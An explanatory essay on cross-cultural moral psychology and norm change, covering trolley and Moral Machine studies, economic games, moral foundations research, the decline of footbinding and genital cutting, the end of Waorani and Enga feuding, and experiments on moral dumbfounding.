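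Neither project reached small-scale societies. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* describes a version of the trolley problem adapted for the Yali, who farm gardens in Indonesian Papua, with a falling tree in place of the trolley. The odds that a Yali participant would push the tree onto one person to save five were 73 per cent smaller than the odds for a Canadian. Depending on the Canadian rate, this could mean that most Yali would still push the tree or that most would not. If 80 per cent of Canadians would push it, about 52 per cent of Yali would too, but if 60 per cent of Canadians would, only about 29 per cent of Yali would. Białek, one of the researchers, describes a reversal, in which the Yali would rather let many people die than actively sacrifice fewer. Not all small-scale farming societies lean this way, since *Small-scale utilitarianism*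 reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

The 42-country answers came from an extra page on the Moral Machine, a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. In the site's main task, visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in ways such as size, age, sex, species and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports the results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since given the same dilemmas to language models.

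Overall, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues grouped countries by the similarity of their answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries.

These are differences in how strongly people hold each preference, and they lead to different priorities when two preferences conflict. Two people may both want to save the young and to save as many people as possible. If a car must hit either one child or two old people, the person who cares more about numbers will spare the old people, and the person who cares more about youth will spare the child.

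The visitors were volunteers who had found a popular website, and they had to choose one group or the other. Anyone who thought age should not count could not say so. The choices therefore show which way people lean when they have to pick, which is weaker evidence about the rule they would want a car to follow.

### Games with real money

In economic games, participants divide real money, so their choices have consequences for them, unlike choices about imaginary cars. In the best-known, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer above zero, and the first would offer as little as possible.

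The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this and related games in 15 small-scale societies for *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). People in every society departed from the selfish prediction, but average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among groups such as the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Awad and colleagues summarise this work as showing that most people do not act purely out of self-interest, but that cultures differ in what they expect of a fair player.

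Societies differed in which offers they rejected as well as how often they rejected them. The Machiguenga almost never turned down a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half, which a selfish player would never do and few students in rich countries would consider. Henrich and colleagues connected this to local gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation.

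Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation outside the family. With only 15 societies, this correlation cannot show that markets make people fairer. Players in different societies may also have understood the games differently. Orma herders in Kenya recognised one of the other games, in which players contribute to a common fund, as *harambee*, the country's practice of collecting money for community projects. Players who think of a familiar institution may follow its rules, in which case the experiment measures those rules more than any general attitude to fairness.

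### Moral foundations theory

According to moral foundations theory, cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitions available to people everywhere. The original theory had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In this view, societies mostly share their moral concerns but differ in how much weight they give each one. Researchers measure these weights with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how much they agree with moral statements or how relevant various concerns are to their judgments.

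The first version had serious problems outside the West. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, acknowledge that early comparisons of East and West relied on people who had found an academic website and answered in English. Critics also argued that "fairness" combined two ideas, that everyone should have roughly equal shares and that people should receive what their work deserves.

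Atari and colleagues therefore divided fairness into equality and proportionality and wrote a new questionnaire of 36 statements, six for each foundation. One equality statement is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and one proportionality statement is that people who work harder should end up with more money. In the main cross-cultural test, 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 200 in each, answered in local languages. The researchers recruited them through online panels to balance age, sex and politics.

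The relation between the two kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, differed by country. Their correlation averaged 0.21 across the 19 countries. In the United Arab Emirates, people who endorsed equality more strongly also tended to endorse proportionality, with a correlation of 0.47. The two views were essentially unrelated in Belgium, where the correlation was −0.04. Two countries could therefore have the same average scores on both foundations but differ in how strongly the two were correlated.

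Atari and colleagues also treated the six foundations as a network linked by statistical associations, and found that the most influential foundations differed between populations. For example, loyalty might be closely tied to most other concerns in one population, while care has the most links in another. They take this as support for a pluralist view of morality, in which no single concern underlies the rest everywhere.

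Some of the variation may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes. Agreement counts as endorsement on all 36 statements, so this habit would raise the correlation between any two foundations. Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more separate in WEIRD societies, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, and their measure of cultural distance from the United States did not cover Belgium or the Emirates, the two extremes.

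To compare average scores, researchers also need to know that a statement works the same way everywhere. If an Argentine and a Kenyan care equally about purity, they should give about the same answer on whether to treat the human body like a temple. If the Argentine reliably answers differently, a gap between the national averages partly reflects the statement itself. Psychologists call the absence of such distortions *measurement invariance*. Atari and colleagues allowed up to 25 per cent of the values for each foundation to be distorted. For the baseline level of answers, care passed with 5 per cent distorted, and loyalty was just under the limit at 24.6 per cent. Purity failed at 39.5 per cent, and the statement about the temple had the most distortion.

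PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that purity was the moral foundation most strongly related to cultural variation, and that people in less WEIRD societies endorsed it more. This agrees with what ethnographers describe, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the purity scale was the only one that failed the test.

Researchers also disagree about the older questionnaire. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* examines a short form in 30 societies and defends its five-part structure. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries that found the scores unsuitable for comparison. These conclusions can both be true, because the same statements can cluster together everywhere even though people with equal concern may answer them differently.

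### Foreigners, forests and murderers

The Moral Expansiveness Scale is now a standard questionnaire for measuring to whom people feel moral obligations, which Westermarck traced through ethnographic reports. It asks people to place 30 entities, including a relative, a refugee, a coral reef and a murderer, in four rings, from the inner circle, which carries a strong personal obligation, to the area outside, which carries none. American adults had placed the entities in a consistent order, but researchers had tested the scale almost entirely in English-speaking countries.

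Işıl Ayça Akkuş, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues checked the order in 41 cultural groups. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports their results from 6,561 university students, who filled in the scale in 2018 and 2019. Students broadly agreed in placing family and friends first and violent criminals last, but they disagreed about the middle. Only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

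An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, reports that 11 of the 13 rankings in the American order held on average across the groups. Countries culturally closer to the United States had orders more similar to the American one. The groups differed most over animals and the environment.

This is the clearest case of shared values with different priorities. The students gave moral weight to both foreigners and forests, but differed over which they owed more. However, each student rated the entities separately, so the ratings do not show what they would do if they had to choose. A student who feels more responsible for a local forest than for a foreign citizen might still save the citizen rather than the forest from a fire.

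Moral views also differ widely within countries. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) combined student surveys with nationally representative samples of 640,178 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature above people outside their own groups, and about 35 per cent did the opposite. National characteristics explained only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned. A country's average is therefore a poor guide to what any one of its citizens thinks.

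People may agree more about why something deserves moral concern than about how much it deserves. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) reports a study of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity depended most on how much they thought it could feel. People who share that criterion could still rank animals differently because they disagree about what each animal can feel.

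### Where to look for reversed verdicts

Few of these experiments found outright reversals, partly because researchers who want one story to work in 42 countries choose one that needs no local knowledge, such as a story about a runaway vehicle. Such stories leave out most rules about marriage, food, mourning and worship, where opposite verdicts are more likely.

Atari and colleagues describe a 1987 study that did ask about such rules. Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. People in Western cultures see nothing wrong with either. Asch's point about meaning applies here, since the Brahmin rule depends on a belief that death pollutes, and an American who cuts his hair that week shows his father no disrespect. Brahmins and Americans may agree that a son should honour his father, even though they disagree about the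 haircut.

Other reversals concern whom a rule protects, as with the Bedouin cattle raiders. Nichols cites the Mbuti of central Africa, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from outsiders. A question about stealing in general would not reveal this distinction. In the Pew polls, nearly all Nigerians but very few Germans condemned homosexuality, a much clearer reversal than any in the trolley studies.

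### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Participants in these studies are often more alike than the populations of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 trolley participants who gave Awad and colleagues demographic information, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Bago and colleagues' participants were also mostly young, educated and online. If such people read the same websites and attend similar universities, their answers may understate the differences between their societies as a whole.

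The 41-group study also samples cultures unevenly. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* evidently describes the same dataset, with students from 41 universities in 35 countries. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland count as four groups, and the northern and southern United States as two. Nine of the 41 groups come from mainly English-speaking populations and three from Africa. Because the sample reflects where researchers had collected data, the finding that 21 of 41 groups put foreigners above forests does not mean that half of the world's cultures do.

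To check their translations, Awad and colleagues had one person translate each story and another translate it back, then compared the result with the original. This catches wrong words, but it cannot show whether the situation makes sense to the reader. Bago and colleagues used speedboat stories originally meant for Americans, and they suspect that some participants elsewhere struggled to follow them. Given the confusion rates in the East and South, some apparent cultural differences could be differences in comprehension.

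People can also understand every word of a question and still take it to mean something the researcher didn't intend. For decades, questionnaires suggested that Americans were as collectivistic as people in China or Japan, which puzzled psychologists who knew those societies. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 12,000 people in 100 cultures that traced the result to a confusion between warm feelings and binding duties. An American who loves spending time with her grandmother may score as highly as a Chinese woman who feels bound to obey hers. Thomas Talhelm and his co-authors call this confusion a fundamental mistake (*How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026).

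The mistake of mixing affection with duty in survey questions may affect the trolley results too. Bago and colleagues predicted that bodily force and intention would matter more to people in collectivistic cultures, but found no strong evidence for this. They measured collectivism partly by questionnaire, and if their questions also mixed affection with duty, the prediction has not yet been tested fairly.

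## How societies give up or change moral norms

Surveys and experiments record what people condemn at one moment, but societies also abandon norms they once defended. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero by 1919. These figures presumably describe successive generations of girls, since an adult's bound feet don't return to normal. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) takes them from a sociologist's survey and asks how a custom about a thousand years old could end so fast.

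What people do can differ from what they think is right, as it did with abandoned infants in Rome, so these figures alone don't show that parents had come to think footbinding wrong.

### New factual beliefs

Footbinding started when a girl was about six to eight. Her family bent the four smaller toes under each foot and bandaged the foot tightly, day and night, until it set at about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died. Many Chinese still believed that footbinding promoted health and fertility, so better information could have given them a reason to stop.

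Some false beliefs are hard to correct because testing them seems too dangerous. Mackie calls this a belief trap. His examples come from female genital cutting in Africa, which he compares with footbinding. Some groups in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched the mother's clitoris during birth. A family could test this only by leaving a daughter uncut and risking the life of her child. Where every woman has been cut, women also can't compare themselves with anyone who hasn't been. Sudanese women who told one interviewer that they urinated normally said, when she asked, that it took about 15 minutes.

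People who oppose a norm may still follow it. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted to abolish genital cutting. Yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have their own daughters cut.

### Coordinated pledges

Mackie attributes the students' answers to the marriage market. If men expect a respectable wife to have undergone cutting, a family that stops alone may leave its daughter without a husband, whatever the family thinks of the practice. He treats footbinding and genital cutting as conventions, patterns that each person follows because they expect others to. The standard example is driving on one side of the road. Sweden switched all its traffic from left to right at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in 1967, because a driver who switched alone would have risked a crash.

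The table illustrates his argument with invented numbers. It shows the value to one family of binding its daughters' feet or leaving them natural, depending on how many of the 100 other families in its marriage market don't bind. The value of binding when every family binds is set at zero.

| Other families choosing natural feet | Binding | Natural feet | Binding, after a campaign | Natural feet, after a campaign |
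|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −20 |
| 19 | 3.8 | −11 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 38 | 7.6 | 8 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 100 | 20 | 70 | 15 | 80 |

As more families leave their daughters' feet unbound, natural feet become more valuable because more young men will marry women who have them. Footbinding also becomes slightly more valuable, because bound feet set a daughter apart more when fewer girls have them.

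A family that stops footbinding alone drops from 0 to −30. If about 30 families stop together and their sons marry each other's daughters, each family is back at 0. But a family that then went back to binding would get 6, so the group needs a deterrent, such as a public pledge that would damage the family's honour if broken. Once 38 families have stopped, natural feet are worth more than binding, so the rest have a reason to switch without a pledge.

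The members can also lower this tipping point by telling people about the harm. In the last two columns, a campaign has made binding less attractive and natural feet more attractive. This lowers the tipping point to 19 families, fewer than the 30 that have already pledged.

Missionaries in China founded the first pledge society against footbinding for their converts in 1874. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Reformers then took the method to non-Christians, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The societies also publicised that no other country bound women's feet and that foreigners ridiculed China for it. Parents chose to join, though national humiliation was part of the pressure on them.

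### New incentives

Mackie summarises a rival explanation by the anthropologist Hill Gates, based on women's work. Gates's survey found more footbinding in places where women did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home. She thinks the practice declined when cheap factory goods replaced what these women made. Her respondents almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding, which is hard for Mackie to explain if the societies' campaign was decisive.

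Mackie replies that reformers and urban elites may have influenced villagers indirectly, and that families did weigh a daughter's marriage prospects against their need for her labour. He adds that greater wealth could encourage footbinding. An observer in 1865 thought that, if not for poverty, all Chinese women would have small feet within a generation or two. In parts of Sudan, less advantaged families took up infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, to improve their daughters' chances of marrying high-status traders.

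Gates also found that footbinding ended quickly wherever it ended, so the speed of the change in Tinghsien cannot show which explanation is right. Comparing similar districts with and without pledge societies would be a better test.

### Genital cutting in Senegal and Sudan

Mackie predicted in 1996 that pledges would also work against genital cutting. He later wrote that villages in Senegal had come up with the method without knowing of his article, and that it had succeeded unequivocally in one of them, Malicounda. The villagers devised their own pledges after discussion, so outsiders did not impose the change. But a public declaration does not show how many girls are still cut.

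If female genital cutting is a social coordination norm, with each family doing what most others do, then nearly every family in a community should practise it or nearly none should. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in 45 Sudanese communities in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015). Parents might have answered falsely if asked directly, so the researchers used henna on the feet of girls starting school as a sign of recent cutting. They found that rates varied smoothly across communities, and many communities had a mix of families that cut and families that did not.

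A defender of the convention account can reply that families differ in how strongly they favour cutting and that marriage markets cross village boundaries. Mackie's original article allowed for both, and either could produce a stable mixture of families that cut and families that don't. However, this reply weakens the case for pledges. If some families will cut their daughters whatever others do, a pledge by the willing families won't change what they do.

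Mixed communities also contain local people who already oppose cutting, and Vogt and colleagues made use of this in *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting* (2016). They produced four versions of a feature film about an extended Sudanese family. In three of them, relatives argued about whether to continue cutting; one focused on personal values, another on marriage prospects, and the third on both. The fourth left the subject out and served as a control. The researchers randomly assigned the films in two experiments with nearly 8,000 people.

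Researchers measured attitudes indirectly by testing how quickly people paired cut and uncut girls with good and bad words. The films about cutting improved attitudes to uncut girls, and the effect of the combined version lasted longest. The experiments did not establish whether fewer girls were cut, but they do show that people may reconsider a norm when they hear members of their own society disagree about it, without a foreigner telling them that their culture is wrong.

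### Corrected beliefs about what others think

Sometimes most people in a group reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others support it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an example in Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband usually had the final say on whether his wife took a job. The researchers questioned 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Privately, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in the room agreed.

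The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. Six per cent of the informed men's wives had interviewed for such a job, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The share who had such a job was only slightly higher among the informed men's wives, and that difference could have been due to chance.

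Most of these men already approved of women working. The experiment changed what they expected other men to think of them, and did not need to change their own moral views. Norms can change quickly in such cases because the old norm has already lost private support. The experiment measured men's opinions and offered the choice to men, so it provides little evidence about how freely their wives decided.

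### Outside force

Governments have often tried to abolish norms by decree. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 with severe penalties, but the ban failed, as did another edict in 1847. The Nationalist government's ban of 1912 succeeded in many places, but leading Chinese opinion had already turned against the practice. Catholic missionaries in seventeenth-century Egypt also tried a ban, forbidding their converts to practise genital cutting. Male converts refused to marry uncut women and returned to the Coptic Church, until the Vatican gave way and permitted the cutting.

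A credible threat can change a norm much faster. The Ilongot of the Philippines used to take the heads of outsiders, and said that this relieved the rage they felt when a relative died. Boster, Yost and Peeke retell the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo's account of how the practice ended in *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*. In 1972, the Ilongot heard rumours that the government would punish headhunting by firing squad, and the men agreed to stop. They still felt grief and rage, and two years later they began to consider converting to Christianity, partly because it made bereavement easier to bear.

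### The end of feuding among the Waorani

Boster and colleagues' article is mainly about the Waorani of eastern Ecuador, who numbered about 600 at their first peaceful contact with outsiders in 1958. Their genealogies suggest that more than 60 per cent of deaths in earlier generations were violent. When a relative died, even from a snakebite, men often blamed sorcery by an enemy and went to spear him, and his relatives then sought revenge on the attackers.

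Boster and colleagues argue that displays of rage helped to protect people from a first attack, since nobody wants to provoke a man who will retaliate whatever the consequences. But once someone had been killed, the same rage kept both sides fighting. The Waorani knew that they were destroying themselves and tried to make peace by giving meat and hammocks and exchanging spouses, but these truces kept breaking down. On this account, they lacked a convincing way to show that they would not take revenge.

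Christianity gave the Waorani a way to stop revenge killing. After Waorani men killed five missionaries, the sister of one victim and the widow of another came to live among them and did not seek revenge. Dayömæ, a Waorani relative of the killers, brought them the new teaching. Geketa, a feared leader of raids and an early convert, told his family not to avenge him if anyone killed him. When young Waorani men killed his sister, he refused to retaliate. Everybody knew how dangerous he was, so his restraint did not look like weakness. Between 1967 and 1973, more than 500 people moved to the converts' settlement, where former enemies fed and nursed them.

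The change also involved a new general rule against revenge. The Waorani language had no single word for revenge, and people could practise it without one because each killing had its own known cause. To forbid it, somebody had to describe it in general terms. The translation of a six-word biblical phrase about vengeance took 21 words.

Boster and colleagues argue that the Waorani largely made this peace themselves, because there were too few missionaries, and the Waorani were too scattered, for anyone to force them to convert. They acknowledge that the settlement offered food, medicine, trade goods and possible spouses, and that some people may have kept the peace to protect these benefits. One reviewer worried about bias because Peeke had helped translate the New Testament into the Waorani language. Boster and colleagues replied that they had presented their analysis before she became a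 coauthor.

Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous peoples, gives a very different account, in which missionaries, oil interests and the government forced the Waorani to give up their traditional way of life. The two accounts are partly about different things, since people can seize a chance to end a feud and still have little choice about losing their land. Not all Waorani gave up killing. In 2003, members of one extended family killed 12 Taromenane, a related people who had stayed in isolation. The family may have kept the old norm or applied the new one only to other Waorani.

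### Peace-making among the Enga

The Enga of Papua New Guinea ended many of their wars through their own institutions, although the peace has since broken down in places. About half a million Enga live in clans of several hundred people. A clan that suffered a killing, rape or theft had to show that it could defend itself. The wars had rules that limited the damage, and clans ended them by paying compensation in pigs. Australian colonial officers suppressed the fighting from the 1950s, but it resumed shortly before independence in 1975.

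In 1990, young Enga men began to use shotguns and assault rifles, though most Enga objected. *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), a University of Utah release on research by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and the Enga law graduate Nitze Pupu, reports that about 500 wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
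| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, but the Enga were stopping them sooner, and few broke out in 2010 and 2011. Wiessner gives three reasons. The first is that people were exhausted and had lost land, schools and missions. They then turned to village courts, which the state authorised but local leaders ran by custom. Christianity did not stop wars by itself, but it gave people a language for peace once they wanted it. *Toward peace*, by Wiessner and Pupu, draws on 129 sessions of these courts as well as the war records. The sequence fits their explanation, but the exhaustion and the courts' work overlapped in time, so the figures cannot separate their effects.

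Wiessner (2020), in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, describes how the village courts deal with lesser disputes. Magistrates sit in the open air before 30 to more than 200 people and hear all sides. They concentrate on compensating the victim and bringing the wrongdoer back into the community, and relatives often help to pay. She also reports that defending the clan had been a central duty of men, but as guns made wars more destructive, communities gradually began to accept that many men refused to fight.

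Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that discontented youths and disputes over natural resources could start another cycle of war. UCDP, a conflict database at Uppsala University, records hundreds of deaths from clashes in the region by the end of August 2023. The groups involved signed a ceasefire that September, but fighting resumed in February 2024, and at least 49 people died on 18 February, according to Alois (2024), in *Q&A*. Devpolicy Blog (2025) discusses further killings that September and argues that peace needs continued work after the formal settlement. In January 2026, NBC News reported two more deaths in breach of a police ceasefire (*Two killed as tribal violence rekindles on Western Highlands-Enga border*).

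The location of the violence supports part of the warning. O'Regan (2026), in *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, mapped incidents from 1980 to 2024 and found that those in Enga were concentrated near the Porgera gold mine, where people have long fought over land and royalties. Some of the Enga, who had chosen peace when war became too destructive, returned to war when they had something new to fight over.

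### Moral arguments and public opinion

People also change their moral views through persuasion. *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a position with better harm and fairness arguments than its rival should gain support over time, among conservatives as well as liberals. This is because nearly everyone accepts arguments about harm and fairness, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives.

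A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let *p* be the share of people who support a position. Each year, arguments win over a share *a* of its opponents and turn away a share *b* of its supporters. Support the following year is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

and it eventually settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose that 20 per cent of both liberals and conservatives support the position at first, and that arguments about harm and fairness persuade 3 per cent of opponents in each group to support it every year. Suppose also that counter-arguments persuade 1 per cent of liberal supporters to drop it every year, and 2 per cent of conservative supporters, because conservatives also respond to appeals to purity or authority. After 44 years, support has risen to 66 per cent among liberals and 56 per cent among conservatives.

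Strimling and colleagues tested the theory on 44 years of American polls covering 74 moral issues. They asked people which kinds of argument applied to each position, then used the answers to calculate its advantage over the opposite position in harm and fairness arguments. As predicted, positions with this advantage were more popular among liberals than conservatives and gained support in both groups. Support grew faster for positions with a bigger advantage. This helps to explain why opinion on gay rights moved so quickly. On abortion, where both sides can appeal to harm, the theory predicts slower change.

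However, the raters judged the arguments after most of the change had happened, when the winning side's arguments were familiar and may have seemed more relevant than they did decades earlier. The polls also covered only the United States, and they cannot settle the philosophical disagreement about whether opinion that moves in this direction gets closer to moral truth.

### Diverging values across countries

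Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found in *Worldwide divergence of values* that societies' values have grown less alike, although we might expect the opposite if harm and fairness arguments work on nearly everyone. They analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures to 40 World Values Survey questions asked between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured the spread of the countries' averages and whether it grew.

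Differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. They grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution and 61 per cent on euthanasia, mainly because rich Western countries and the rest of the world moved further apart on tolerance and individual freedom.

The survey added countries over time, which alone could have made values look more varied. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for each of three decades. Values in these countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

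A position can gain support in two societies while the gap between them widens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rated justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Strimling and colleagues would expect, but the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. In the simplified model, this happens whenever arguments for the position persuade people faster in one society, or counter-arguments are stronger in the other. Support may then settle at different levels in the two societies, so that they never agree.

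Other changes are harder to reconcile with the theory. Between the first and last surveys, the share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. If the two countries differed only in how fast they were changing, both shares would have moved in the same direction. Either arguments for obedience became more persuasive in Pakistan, or something other than argument influenced people's views. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that non-Western countries may have used their growing wealth and power to affirm their own traditions.

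They also found that neighbouring countries became more alike in their values. The association between countries' proximity and the similarity of their values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, and similar wealth alone could not explain this association. Agreement was therefore growing within regions while it shrank across the world.

### Why change under pressure is weak evidence about reflection

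The marriage market helped both to spread footbinding and to end it. Over several centuries, the custom passed from the imperial palace to the upper classes and then to poorer families, as parents competed for better matches. In both periods, parents were responding to what other families did, and such pressure can spread or end a norm whatever its merits. The end of footbinding therefore doesn't show what Chinese parents would endorse on reflection, any more than its spread does.

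The Enga fought less under armed colonial rule and again when they were exhausted, but returned to fighting when conditions changed. Force and hardship may therefore have reduced the fighting without convincing the Enga that war was wrong.

A norm's survival is also poor evidence that people agree with it. Most of the Somali students had concluded that genital cutting should end, yet most of the women among them still planned to have their daughters cut.

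To learn whether a norm is reflectively stable, researchers need people who can hear the arguments and then keep or drop the norm without losing much either way. Experiments on individual reflection try to create these conditions. Geketa's case is better evidence than most because he had lived by both norms and kept to the new one even though his sister's unavenged death troubled him for many years. But he knew that a single spearing could restart the feud, so his restraint doesn't show what he would have thought right if revenge had carried no such danger.

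## What reflection does to people's moral views

In experiments on reflection, researchers give people time to think, present them with an argument, ask for their reasons or have them talk with a group, then see whether this affects their moral verdicts. Participants in these experiments lose little by changing their minds.

The results are easy to misread because change, convergence and conformity can look alike. Suppose four people rate an act's acceptability 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If they discuss it and then give 4, 6, 8 and 10, all four have changed their ratings, but they are as far apart as before. If they all give 5, they have converged, although their average hasn't changed. In these experiments, convergence means agreement measured after minutes or days of thought, which is far from the ideal reflection some philosophers have in mind.

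*Conformity* means going along with others to fit in or to satisfy someone in charge, without being persuaded by their reasons. If the four people all say 5 aloud but write 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a private form, they have only conformed. Private answers and follow-up questions weeks later help researchers detect this.

### Moral dumbfounding

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, described interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats flesh from a donated body.

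The researchers had written these stories so that the acts in them harmed no one. When a student condemned the act and named a harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled that harm out. Many students eventually said they knew the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means keeping a moral judgment, stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it. The share who accepted what Julie and Mark did rose from 20 to 32 per cent during the interview, a shift of about four people.

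Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly look for reasons afterwards. If so, arguments may do little to get people with opposed intuitions to agree.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the students had reasons all along. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. This second group found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody close to them would suffer (20).

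Royzman and his co-authors then interviewed 28 students in much the same way as the original researchers. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings' behaviour, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the siblings or people close to them to suffer. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those questioned said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm would occur. To conform, the students had changed the reasons they were willing to give, but they kept their beliefs and verdicts.

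In a third study, 53 students completed surveys over six weeks. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Ten of these 14 accepted the siblings' behaviour, and the researchers interviewed the four who did not. One woman changed her verdict on the siblings. Another kept her verdict but gave up the principle about harm. One man said he had only been reporting society's norm. The other man kept both his verdict and the principle but could not reconcile them, so Royzman and his colleagues counted one dumbfounded person out of 53.

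The two women started with the same inconsistency and resolved it in opposite ways. Careful thought can therefore make each person's views more consistent without making people agree.

Students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed were also much more likely to disapprove. This partly supports a defusing explanation, in which people disagree about the siblings partly because they expect different consequences. However, as Royzman and his colleagues acknowledge, the disapproval could instead cause the doubt, because people who already think an act is wrong tend to infer that it must do harm.

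*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture notes, defends the original work, noting that the 2000 study compared harmless stories with harmful ones and predicted more dumbfounding in the harmless ones, a prediction Royzman and his colleagues did not test. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, also object to how Royzman's group excluded people who endorsed a reason. They put the rate of false exclusions at 50 per cent under those criteria and below 10 per cent under their own stricter ones, and some people were still dumbfounded under the stricter criteria.

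### Dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East

McHugh and his co-authors also ran the first tests of dumbfounding outside WEIRD samples. After each story, participants rated the act, then read three counterarguments and a statement defending it. They could reply that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong and they had a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the third reply counted as dumbfounding. After replying, participants rated the act again.

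The table shows results for 42 students at a university in Luoyang, China, and 181 Indian university graduates. In the Heinz story, a man steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. The trolley story is the version in which someone pushes a person off a bridge.

| Story | China: wrong, before → after | India: wrong, before → after | China: dumbfounded | India: dumbfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
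| Heinz | 21% → 24% | 72% → 76% | 19% | 11% |
| Trolley | 40% → 45% | 69% → 68% | 21% | 26% |
| Incest | 60% → 55% | 64% → 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Eating human flesh | 88% → 88% | 80% → 80% | 31% | 24% |

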